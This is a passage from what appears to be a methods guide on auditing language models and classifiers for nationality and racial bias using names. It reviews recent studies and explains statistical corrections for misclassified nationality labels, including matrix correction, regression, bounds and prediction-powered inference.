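In a larger study, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts to see whether models react the same way to names and to several other signs that a user is Black or White, male or female. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries and law, and the models were LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. The study covers only the United States and doesn't test nationality.

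The researchers signalled race by telling the model the user's first name, stating the user's race, rewriting the question in African American English, or adding a conversation from a real Black or White user. The names came from three published lists. For every question, the researchers measured how much the cue changed the model's answer compared with no cue, then checked whether different cues changed the same answers in the same direction.

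Results from the three name lists had an average correlation of about 0.99, even though few names appeared in more than one list. Names and stated race correlated at 0.84, while dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49.

The changes caused by Black names and by White names also correlated at about 0.99. The models seem to have reacted mostly to being given a name at all, and very little to which group it suggested. The agreement between lists is therefore not good evidence that names reliably measure group membership.

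A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that any name changes the answer to question i by cᵢ, and a Black name changes it by a further gᵢ that is unrelated to cᵢ. The correlation between the changes for Black and White names is then

SD(c) / √[SD(c)² + SD(g)²],

where SD is the standard deviation across questions. If SD(c) is 10 points and SD(g) is 1, the correlation is 0.995. Two lists of Black names would correlate perfectly in this example, but they would correlate just as well if gᵢ were zero and the names carried no information about race.

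An auditor could learn more by subtracting the White-name answer from the Black-name answer for each question, separately for each list, and then correlating these differences between lists. The subtraction removes cᵢ, so the results can agree only if the lists produce the same differences between groups. Even then, agreement would show only that the lists carry the same signal. If every list of Pakistani names signals Islam as well as Pakistan, the results will agree on the combined effect of religion and nationality.

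The racial categories in the study's lists are also broad. The names for White men include Shlomo, Stavros and Maksim, which an auditor of national origin would probably assign to Israel, Greece and Russia. One list of Black names includes Mamadou and Fatou, which are common in Senegal and Mali. An audit of nationality can't group these names with American ones, as an audit of race can.

The estimated gap between groups depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that the researchers examined, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results about which race the model favoured. In 32% of cases, an auditor who relied on a single cue would have found a racial gap in a different direction from the one found with the majority of cues.

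Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but the three name lists were among the seven cues that determined that majority, so this is weaker support for using names than it seems. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six cues across seven models and also concludes that findings about bias can change with the cue, even though the cues correlate highly overall.

### Asking the model what it inferred

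Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts and allowed "Unknown" as an answer. The table gives the share of prompts with Black cues for which the model answered "Black".

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| First name (range over three lists) | 5–11% | 0% | 9–36% |
| Dialect | 15% | 0% | 10% |
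| Earlier conversation (range over two sources) | 0–2% | 0% | 0% |

For most of the names, the models did not report the race that the researchers meant to signal. GPT-5.2 inferred the intended race about four times as often with one list as with another, although the correlations made the lists look interchangeable. An auditor who used names and found no racial gap in OLMo2 would have learned little about how the model treats people it identifies as Black.

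The race that GPT-5.2 inferred predicted its salary advice better than the race the researchers had signalled. The inferred race was associated with a difference of about $1,240, while the signalled race was associated with a difference of about $240 that was not statistically significant. Neither had a significant effect on answers to health and legal questions. Part of the gap between the two salary figures could reflect the type of cue, because the model nearly always inferred race when the prompt stated it but seldom when the prompt contained a name.

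A model can also react to a cue without inferring the group. OLMo2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers. The wording of the question apparently changed the answer by itself. An unusual name could have a similar effect, so asking a model to identify the country won't reveal every way a name can affect its answers.

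### Tests of hiring models

Recent hiring tests have mostly found that names have small effects on average, but some also found large differences for individual applicants. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries using invented CVs and real job advertisements. Each CV appeared under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender in the United States.

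The summaries' average length differed between groups by less than one word, and their average tone by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The facts in the summaries also stayed mostly the same, but the sentence judging whether the applicant suited the job sometimes changed a great deal with the name, especially in the open-weight models. When the researchers had a language model make hiring decisions from the summaries, these changes made its decisions less stable but did not consistently favour any group.

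Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so Nghiem and colleagues ran every version twice to compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of asking again. Word choice differed slightly more between names than between repeated runs, so the names had an effect, although it nearly vanished in the averages.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a similar contrast in four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have special protection under India's constitution, with other Indian surnames. The type of surname had no statistically significant effect on the scores.

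Some individual gaps were large, however. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nadar is the surname from the protected group. Both names had scored 85 on the full CV. Another model scored a CV 23 points higher with a surname from the protected group. The researchers picked these cases after seeing the results, and a large set of scores will contain some big gaps by chance. Scoring both versions of a CV several more times would show whether the names caused the gap.

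None of these hiring tests compares nationalities, so their small average differences don't show that national origin in names has no effect on models. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, come closer to such a comparison, with 45,000 full names from nine groups, including Chinese, Indian, Iranian, Russian and Thai. They gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 only each person's name and asked them to predict the person's score in a mathematics competition and rate the person's authenticity.

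The models ranked the groups clearly, but GPT-4o mini's ranking depended on the writing system. In Thai prompts, it ranked Chinese names sixth for mathematics when they were written in Thai script and first when in Latin letters. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 among the three conditions with Latin letters, but only 0.66 between those and the two conditions with Chinese or Thai script. DeepSeek-V3's mathematics rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.90.

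An audit in English could therefore misrepresent how GPT-4o mini treats the same people in Bangkok. The prompts are also artificial, because a model that has only a name must either use it or give everyone the same score. A CV supplies better evidence, which could explain why names have smaller average effects in hiring tests. These studies can't confirm that explanation, because they differ in models and groups as well as prompts.

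### Names in social media posts

An auditor can test a moderation filter by swapping the names in posts. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, did this with 8,891 random English tweets and classifiers for hate speech, offensive language, emotion and sentiment. Their software found the personal names in each tweet and replaced them with common names from a given country, 50 times per country.

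| Names from | Tweets classed as hateful | Tweets classed as offensive | Tweets classed as angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +23.5% | +4.8% | +2.7% |
| United States | +22.0% | +6.1% | +4.0% |
| India | +10.0% | −1.6% | +8.7% |
| Turkey | +7.5% | −0.3% | +4.8% |
| Morocco | +2.0% | −4.9% | +60.3% |

The figures are changes in the number of tweets in each class relative to the original tweets. Moroccan names made the emotion classifier far more likely to detect anger, but the hate speech classifier flagged tweets with British and American names most often. An auditor who tested only one classifier could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

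The increases in hateful tweets also start from a low base. With British names, hateful tweets rose by 23.5% while the others fell by only 0.2%, which implies that the classifier had marked roughly 1% of the original tweets as hateful.

The names belong to people mentioned in the tweets, not to the people who wrote them. The test shows that a filter might treat an insult to Oliver differently from an insult to Youssef, but not whether the filter deletes more posts by Moroccans. Testing that would require changing the author's name, which many filters never receive. Moroccan users may mention Moroccan names more often, but the auditor would need real posts to know how much that matters.

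The classifiers seem to respond partly to how familiar a name is. Barriere and Cifuentes measured how surprising each version of a tweet was to the underlying language model. Among versions of the same tweet, the classifiers tended to rate those with less surprising names as more positive, though the correlation was weak (about 0.14). A rare British name could therefore lose some of the advantage of a common one, even though both signal the same country.

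These results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers come from work published in 2020 and 2022 and are much smaller than current language models. But the distinction between authors and the people they mention applies equally to newer filters.

### No bias or a weak cue

If a substitution audit finds no gap, the auditor can repeat it with the nationality stated in the document, for example in a line that gives the applicant's citizenship. The two results together are more informative than either alone:

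| Gap with nationality stated | Gap with names | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model reacts to nationality, and the names probably convey it |
| Yes | No | The names may be a weak cue, or the model may react less to an implied nationality |
| No | Yes | The names may signal something else, such as class or religion, or the model may avoid reacting to stated nationality |
| No | No | The model probably doesn't react to nationality in this task |

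If a gap appears when the prompt states nationality but not when only a name suggests it, the auditor can ask the model, in a separate prompt, which country each name comes from. If the model identifies the right country for nearly all the names but scores them equally, a weak cue is unlikely to explain why the names produced no gap. If it fails to identify most of them, the name-based test has hardly measured its reaction to nationality.

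The recognition rate also shows how large a reaction the audit could have missed. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1 to +1 point, and that names affect the score only when the model recognises their country. If the model recognises 90% of the names, the audit rules out an average reaction of more than about 1.1 points to a recognised name, but if it recognises only 10%, the audit rules out only average reactions of more than 10 points.

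A result that is not statistically significant does not by itself set such a limit. An audit with five names per country could easily miss a 4-point gap if the standard error of the gap is 2.7 points, as in the earlier example. The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap would matter and use enough names to detect it.

A model may treat individual names differently even when the average effect is precisely estimated at zero. If it adds 10 points for half of the Nigerian names and subtracts 10 for the other half, the Nigerian average doesn't change. The auditor can detect this by scoring each name repeatedly on the same CVs and checking whether the names' average scores differ by more than repeated runs of a single name do.

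## Correcting a disparity for labelling error

In a record audit, an auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can try to estimate the disparity that correct labels would have shown. Several methods for doing this can give very different estimates from the same data, because each relies on a different assumption about how the system treated the mislabelled people.

### Solving for the true averages

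The average score for each label is a weighted average of the countries' true averages, and the confusion matrix gives the weights. If there are as many labels as countries, the auditor usually has enough equations to solve for the true averages, a method called matrix correction.

In the pool of 1,000 applicants, the people labelled British, Nigerian and Ghanaian average 67.69, 62.38 and 64.83 points. With B, N and G for the true averages, the equations are

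67.69 = 0.944B + 0.031N + 0.025G

62.38 = 0.156B + 0.750N + 0.094G

64.83 = 0.333B + 0.167N + 0.500G.

Solving the equations gives B = 68, N = 61 and G = 64, so the auditor recovers the true gap of 7 points between Britons and Nigerians. When an audit compares one nationality with everyone else, the auditor can get the same result by dividing the reported gap by the attenuation factor. For example, a reported gap of 5.8 points and a factor of 0.58 give a true gap of 10 points.

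The proportions have to describe the audited applicants. In the earlier table, the same classifier had a factor of 0.88 where the nationality made up 20% of applicants and 0.58 where it made up 2%. An auditor who used 0.88 for the second pool would correct a disparity of 5.8 points to 6.6 instead of 10. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one applicant pool to another better than precision does, so the auditor should calculate the factor from them.

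The factor of 0.58 is itself an estimate. Suppose the auditor estimated the label's 59% precision by asking 200 people with the label for their nationality. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 52% to 66%, so the corrected gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 11 points. That range treats the reported 5.8 points as exact, but dividing by the factor also magnifies any sampling error in the scores.

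The correction adds much more uncertainty for neighbouring countries with similar names. If each of two labels is right for 60% of people and the other 40% come from the other country, the factor is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The correction divides both the gap and its standard error by this factor, so a gap of 1 point with a standard error of 0.8 becomes a gap of 5 points with a standard error of 4. Small errors in the 60% figure also change the result a lot. If the labels were really right 55% of the time, the corrected gap would be 10 points, and at 65% it would be 3.3. At 50% the equations have no unique solution.

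Small countries have the same problem. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the corrected average for the 50 Ghanaians has a standard error of about 7.8 points, compared with 2.8 if the auditor knew which people were Ghanaian.

Matrix correction also assumes non-differential error, and can make an estimate worse when that assumption is false. In the example where the classifier missed 30 Nigerians with names like David Johnson, the reported gap was 10 points and the true gap was 7. Dividing the reported gap by the attenuation factor of 0.968 raises it to 10.3 points.

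### Using probabilities instead of labels

An auditor can set up similar equations from a classifier's probabilities. If nationality affects the score but the name makes no further difference, the average score of people with a given name is

average(name) = Σ_c P(c | name) · μ(c).

With many names, the auditor can estimate the true averages μ(c) by regressing scores on the probabilities. In the earlier example, applicants whose names were 90% likely to be Nigerian averaged 51 points, and those whose names were 10% likely to be Nigerian averaged 59. If N and B are the true averages for Nigerians and Britons, then 0.9N + 0.1B = 51 and 0.1N + 0.9B = 59, which gives N = 50 and B = 60. This 10-point gap is correct if the model marks down Nigerian degrees but, as before, too large if it responds only to names.

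*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) developed a version of this method called BIRDiE and tested it on North Carolina voters. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting voters by their probabilities of being each race gave 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5 from the same probabilities. A plain regression can produce impossible rates, such as −5%, so BIRDiE uses a Bayesian model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100%.

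Party registration suits the method because a surname probably has little direct effect on how somebody registers. McCartan and colleagues warn that the key assumption fails if a decision-maker discriminates by name, which is often what an auditor of a hiring model suspects. They also warn that "Asian" covers people from many countries, so a surname can predict an Asian person's outcome by indicating the family's country of origin. Nationality labels are more specific, but an Indian surname can still indicate a region, religion or caste.

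Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, tested the regression on mortgage applications from Los Angeles. They measured the ratio of Black to White approval rates, and the typical error fell from 10.6 percentage points with weighting to 2.2 with their method. Some of the improvement came from better probabilities, because they also replaced the standard racial shares with ones matched to applicants' incomes. The test was also partly synthetic, because public mortgage records contain no surnames and the researchers presumably simulated them. Simulated surnames would satisfy the key assumption automatically.

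Regression and weighting make opposite assumptions about the information used to predict nationality. Regression assumes that this information affects the score only through nationality. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest predicting race from the surname alone, because a borrower's address can affect a loan decision in other ways. Weighting assumes that the information captures every way nationality affects the score.

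An auditor of an algorithm can in principle meet the second condition. McCartan and colleagues point out that weighting is appropriate if the probabilities take account of everything the algorithm uses. A model that scores CVs uses only the CV, so among people with identical CVs, nationality can't affect the score. But it is difficult to get a calibrated probability of each nationality given a whole CV. That would require a large set of CVs from people of known nationality, and a language model's best guess from the CV is no substitute.

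The researchers also prove that, in a large sample, regression and weighting give different estimates unless the probabilities separate the groups perfectly or the weighted estimate shows no gap. An auditor who calculates both will nearly always have to explain which assumption is more plausible or, if the model may penalise both names and degrees, report the two estimates as a range.

### Bounds that need no assumption about the errors

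An auditor who trusts neither assumption can calculate the largest and smallest disparity that the data allow. Suppose 60 of every 100 people with a certain name belong to a group, and an employer calls back 40 of the 100. The callback rate for members could be as high as 67% (40 / 60), if all the calls went to members, or as low as zero, if they all went to the 40 non-members.

In general, if p is the share of a name's bearers who belong to the group and y is the share who get a call, the share who both belong and get a call lies between

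max(0, p + y − 1) and min(p, y).

Kallus and colleagues combine these limits across names, or across any other proxy. The auditor multiplies each name's lower limit by the share of applicants who have that name, adds the results, and divides by the group's share of all applicants. This gives the group's lowest possible rate, and the same calculation with the upper limits gives its highest. With two groups, the smallest possible disparity is the first group's lowest rate minus the second's highest, and the largest is the first group's highest rate minus the second's lowest. The researchers prove that these limits are as tight as the data allow.

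The table compares the methods on invented data. Of 200 applicants, all Nigerian or British, 100 have names more common among Nigerians, and 20% of them get a call. The other 100 have names more common among Britons, and 60% of them get a call. In the first column of results, each applicant has a 90% probability of being the likelier nationality for their name, and in the second, 70%. Each result is the British call rate minus the Nigerian call rate, in percentage points.

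| Method | Names 90% informative | Names 70% informative |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 40 | 40 |
| Weighting by probability | 32 | 16 |
| Solving the equations | 50 | 100 (impossible) |
| Bounds | 20 to 60 | −20 to 80 |

With the more informative names, the auditor can be sure, apart from sampling error, that the disparity favours Britons, but can't tell how large it is. With the less informative names, the auditor can't tell which group it favours either.

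With names that are 70% informative, the equations give a callback rate of −10% for Nigerians, which is impossible, and 90% for Britons. Unless the negative rate is due to chance or wrong probabilities, it shows that the assumption behind the equations is false and that the name affects callbacks in some other way. Rates between 0% and 100% would not show that the assumption is true.

Kallus and colleagues also explain why the ambiguity is hard to remove. For each name, the auditor knows how many people belong to the group and how many get a call, which are the row and column totals of a two-by-two table. The table's four entries are unknown, and the totals provide only three independent constraints. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the totals more exact but doesn't add a constraint. The data determine the disparity exactly only if every name perfectly predicts either the group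 or the outcome.

The bounds can be too wide to be of much use. The researchers tried them on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. Every interval contained the true disparity, but all were fairly wide and included zero. Assuming that people with similar incomes have similar patterns of race and approval narrowed the bounds only slightly. In a second example, on doses of the drug warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the bounds were narrow. Names such as Okafor are probably more informative than a county, so bounds might work well for comparing Nigerians with Britons but badly for comparing Uruguayans with Argentines, who share many names.

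These bounds apply to yes-or-no outcomes, so an auditor with scores from 0 to 100 could record whether each applicant scores above the employer's cut-off. The bounds assume nothing about how mislabelled people fare, but they still depend on the probabilities being right for these applicants.

### Asking some of the applicants

The most reliable remedy is to ask a random sample of applicants for their nationality. The auditor could discard the labels and use only the sample, but the labels can make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small number of true values with many predicted ones. For an average, their formula is

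estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (tⱼ − fⱼ).

The first part is the average prediction f over all N people. The second is the average difference between the truth t and the prediction among the n people in the sample, and it removes the bias of the first part. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator.

In a name-based audit, the prediction is about nationality, but the auditor wants an average outcome for each nationality. For a shortlisting rate, she can apply the formula twice. Suppose 16% of 10,000 applicants have the label "Nigeria", and 4.8% have the label and are on the shortlist. The labels alone give a shortlisting rate of 4.8 / 16, or 30%. The auditor then surveys 500 applicants at random:

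| | By label | By true nationality | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 84 | 80 | −0.8 points |
| Nigerian and shortlisted | 22 | 18 | −0.8 points |

Each correction is −4 people divided by 500. The corrected shares are 15.2% and 4.0%, which give a shortlisting rate of 26%. The survey alone gives 18 / 80, or 22.5%. The combined estimate is higher mainly because the labels show that the survey happened to include too few shortlisted Nigerians.

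The labels' effect on precision depends on the country. With the error rates from the pool of 1,000, a survey of 500 people plus labels for 10,000 estimates the share of Nigerians about as precisely as a survey of 830 without labels. For Ghanaians, whom the classifier mostly misses, adding the labels makes the estimate slightly less precise, equivalent to a survey of only 465 people without labels.

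*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ, chosen from the data, in both parts of the formula. A weight of zero drops the labels, and a weight of one gives the original formula. With the best weight for Ghanaians, about 0.44, the survey of 500 is about as good as one of 570. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased.

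An auditor who also wants to adjust for education or experience needs a regression with nationality as an explanatory variable. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to predicted explanatory variables and allows for samples in which some people were more likely to be selected than others.

Unequal sampling is valuable for rare nationalities, because a random 500 people might include only 25 Ghanaians. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, handle it by replacing each person's unknown value with

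f + (R / π)(t − f),

where R is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and π is the probability of being selected. Suppose the auditor surveys half of the people labelled Ghanaian and one in twenty of the others. If an applicant labelled British turns out to be Ghanaian, the formula gives her a value of 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. She stands in for about 19 similar people whom the auditor didn't ask.

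Egami and colleagues call their method design-based supervised learning because it relies on controlling how people enter the sample rather than on accurate labels. In one of their simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but without correction the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their labels were for documents and served as the outcome in a regression, but an auditor can use the formula in the same way as the previous one, first for whether a person is Ghanaian and then for whether a person is both Ghanaian and shortlisted.

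Every applicant must have a known, nonzero chance of being in the sample whose nationality is checked. An auditor who checks only people labelled Nigerian, for example, will never find the Nigerians the classifier missed. The sample must also come from the applicants in the audit, so last year's survey may not correct this year's audit.

Refusals are a bigger practical problem, because the auditor can't control who answers. Kallus and colleagues mention that fear of discrimination makes some patients reluctant to tell health plans their race, and job applicants may feel the same about nationality. If a classifier finds the 70% of Nigerians who have Igbo or Yoruba names but misses the 30% who have English names, and 60% of the first group answer but only 30% of the second, the classifier would appear to find 82% of Nigerians. The auditor can reduce this problem by asking after the hiring decision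 and by following up with people who don't reply.

### Fitting the probabilities to the applicants

Weighting, regression and bounds all need probabilities that are right for the people in the audit. Suppose the table gives certain names a 90% probability of indicating a nationality, but the probability in this pool is only 80%. The corrected gap should then be 67 points, but the table's probabilities would give 50. The first step is to re-weight the probabilities to match the nationalities' shares of the applicant pool. A survey can estimate those shares even if it is far too small to compare the groups' outcomes.

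A language model might provide a rough estimate too. Dasanaike had models classify 500 people from each of several countries' voter rolls and compared the totals with the census. In India, Gemini 3 Flash put the Hindu and Muslim shares within half a percentage point of the official figures. In Uganda, both Gemini and GPT-4o came within 3.3 points for each of ten ethnic groups. Totals can be this accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, because the errors cancel out. But 3.3 points is a large error for a nationality that makes up 2% of applicants, and an employer has no census of its applicants to check the estimate against.

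Re-weighting doesn't remove the weighted estimator's bias when people with the same name but different nationalities have different outcomes. In the table's first column, 90% of people with typically Nigerian names are Nigerian, but if the true gap is 50 points, only 67.5% of the people with those names who get a call are Nigerian.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues deal with this by predicting race from the outcome as well as the name and address. Their estimate of the disparity is unbiased if the probabilities meet a condition they call mean consistency. Roughly, this means that among people with each outcome, the average predicted probability of belonging to a group matches the group's actual share.

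Their method needs some people whose race and outcome are both known. To reduce the number needed, one of their two models starts from census counts for each neighbourhood, scales these down by a factor η so that they don't outweigh the new data, and adds the new counts. An auditor could do the same for a type of name. Suppose a name database contains 1,000 people with such names, 900 of them Nigerian, and the auditor finds that 27 of 40 called-back applicants with these names are Nigerian. With η = 0.01, the database counts as ten people, and the estimated probability that a called-back applicant with such a name is Nigerian is (9 + 27) / (10 + 40), or 72%. The researchers generally got the best results with small values of η. If the new data include nobody from a neighbourhood, the model uses the census counts alone.

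That model also assumes that surnames are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race, so discrimination based on names would still bias its estimates. Their other model avoids this formula by training a classifier on the outcome, the existing probabilities and other information about each person.

The outcome improves the estimate of nationality if the auditor uses a survey to measure how many rejected applicants are Nigerian. Dasanaike's warning against labelling people with information related to the outcome still applies if a language model guesses that rejected applicants are probably foreign, because the audit will then find discrimination whether or not there is any.

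Such a survey can also show which correction to trust. In the table's first column, about 90% of called-back applicants with typically Nigerian names are Nigerian if weighting is right, and about 67.5% are if the equations are right. In a larger pool with the same proportions, asking 50 such applicants their nationality would usually be enough to tell which correction is right.

### Merging countries

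Merging countries into regions makes labels more accurate, but the audit then compares regions instead of countries and can miss disparities between countries. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of Spanish and Mexican applicants, and the model gives Spaniards an average of 70 points, Mexicans 60 and Britons 65. With a single label for Spanish-speaking countries, the auditor would report an average of 65 and no disparity with Britons, although Mexicans score 5 points lower than Britons and 10 points lower than Spaniards.

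The gap reported for a region also depends on the mix of nationalities among applicants. If another employer used the same model but three-quarters of its Spanish-speaking applicants were Mexican, the average for all its Spanish-speaking applicants would be 62.5, and the auditor would report a gap of 2.5 points.

Merging countries into one regional label can hide more of a disparity when the audited model responds to more than names. If two countries share nearly all their names, a model that responds only to names can't treat their citizens very differently, so a regional label hides little. But a model that scores whole CVs can distinguish a Mexican degree from a Spanish one, so it can treat Mexicans and Spaniards very differently even though a name classifier can't separate them.

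The auditor should therefore choose the regions before looking at the outcomes, and report results for single countries wherever the corrected estimates are precise enough to be useful. For a pair of countries with an attenuation factor of 0.2, the auditor may have to report a precise average for the region and a very wide interval for the difference between the two countries. Surveying more people with those two labels would narrow that interval more effectively than any amount of extra unlabelled data.

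### Dropping uncertain names

Discarding names with low probabilities also raises accuracy, but it leaves an unusual group of people. In the earlier population of 1,000 Nigerians and 1,000 Britons, someone with a name like Chukwuemeka Okafor was 87.5% likely to be Nigerian, and someone with a name like David Johnson was 75% likely to be British. A minimum probability of 80% would drop everyone with a name like Johnson, including 300 of the Nigerians and 900 of the Britons, and leave nobody with the label "United Kingdom".

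Lowering the minimum for Britons would restore the comparison group, but the Nigerian group would still include only people with distinctive names. The auditor should report that the result applies only to Nigerians with such names.

Varying the threshold can still test whether the errors are non-differential. If they are, raising the threshold changes the reported gap only by making the labels more precise, and dividing each gap by the attenuation factor for its threshold should give about the same corrected gap. If the corrected gap instead grows from 6 points at a threshold of 50% to 10 points at 90%, and chance can't explain the change, people with distinctive names have different outcomes from their compatriots, so neither the original gap nor the corrected one is a safe estimate for the whole nationality.

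### Corrections for inserted names

For the corresponding check in a substitution audit, the auditor asks the model which country it associates with each name, using a separate prompt that includes the same CV and allows "Unknown" as an answer. If names lower the score by 2 points on average and the model recognises 40% of them, the effect of a recognised name is 2 / 0.4, or 5 points. This is equivalent to dividing by the attenuation factor. It assumes that an unrecognised name has no effect, which may not be true. Tonneau and colleagues found a model whose answers changed with a user's dialect even though it never inferred the user's race from the dialect. They also caution that a model's stated guess is not direct evidence of what happens inside it.

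The auditor should keep names that fail the check and report results with and without them. Removing them, like dropping uncertain names, would leave the most recognisable names, which may also signal religion or a lower social class. The auditor could make better use of the check by asking about those traits too, and then choosing Nigerian and British names that suggest a similar age, gender and class.

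Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people use in real life, checking each one beforehand, and reporting the results separately instead of pooling them. For nationality, an auditor could compare the results from names with those from a stated citizenship, a first language and a place of birth. Changing the cue can also change other features of the prompt. In their study, the type of cue explained 45% of the variation in the prompts' reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. When GPT-5.2 gave salary advice, each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with a recommended salary about $250 lower. An auditor should therefore keep the length and wording of the CVs as similar as possible.

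The analysis also has to treat the names as a sample. In the earlier design, each country has 1,000 scores from 20 names and 50 CVs. With standard deviations of 4 points between names and 10 within them, as before, the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points. An auditor who treated all the scores as independent would get about 0.5. If the gap were 2 points, she would report a clear effect, although she could easily find none with another 20 names from each country.

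The simplest solution is to average the scores for each name and compare the two sets of 20 averages with an ordinary t-test. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between names and between CVs separately, can make the same comparison when some combinations of name and CV are missing. It can also allow the effect of a name to vary between CVs, which matters if the auditor wants the result to apply to other CVs. No statistical model can correct for hand-picked names, so if the auditor chose 20 stereotypical names, the result applies only to names like those.

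### What an audit should report

- **Target:** what "nationality" means in the audit, such as citizenship, birthplace or family origin.
- **Labels:** the classifier or language model and its version, any prompt, the full list of possible labels, and any countries it can't predict.
- **Missing people:** how many people have no label, and how their outcomes compare with everyone else's.
- **Errors:** the confusion matrix for the audited applicants, how the auditor obtained it, and how many people it is based on.
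- **Estimates:** the disparity before and after correction, the assumption behind each correction, and intervals that include uncertainty about the labels. Where possible, the bounds as well.
- **Choices:** results for single countries as well as regions, and at more than one threshold.
- **Inserted names:** every name and how the auditor chose it, the share that the model recognised for each country, the results for each cue, and a standard error that treats names as a sample.
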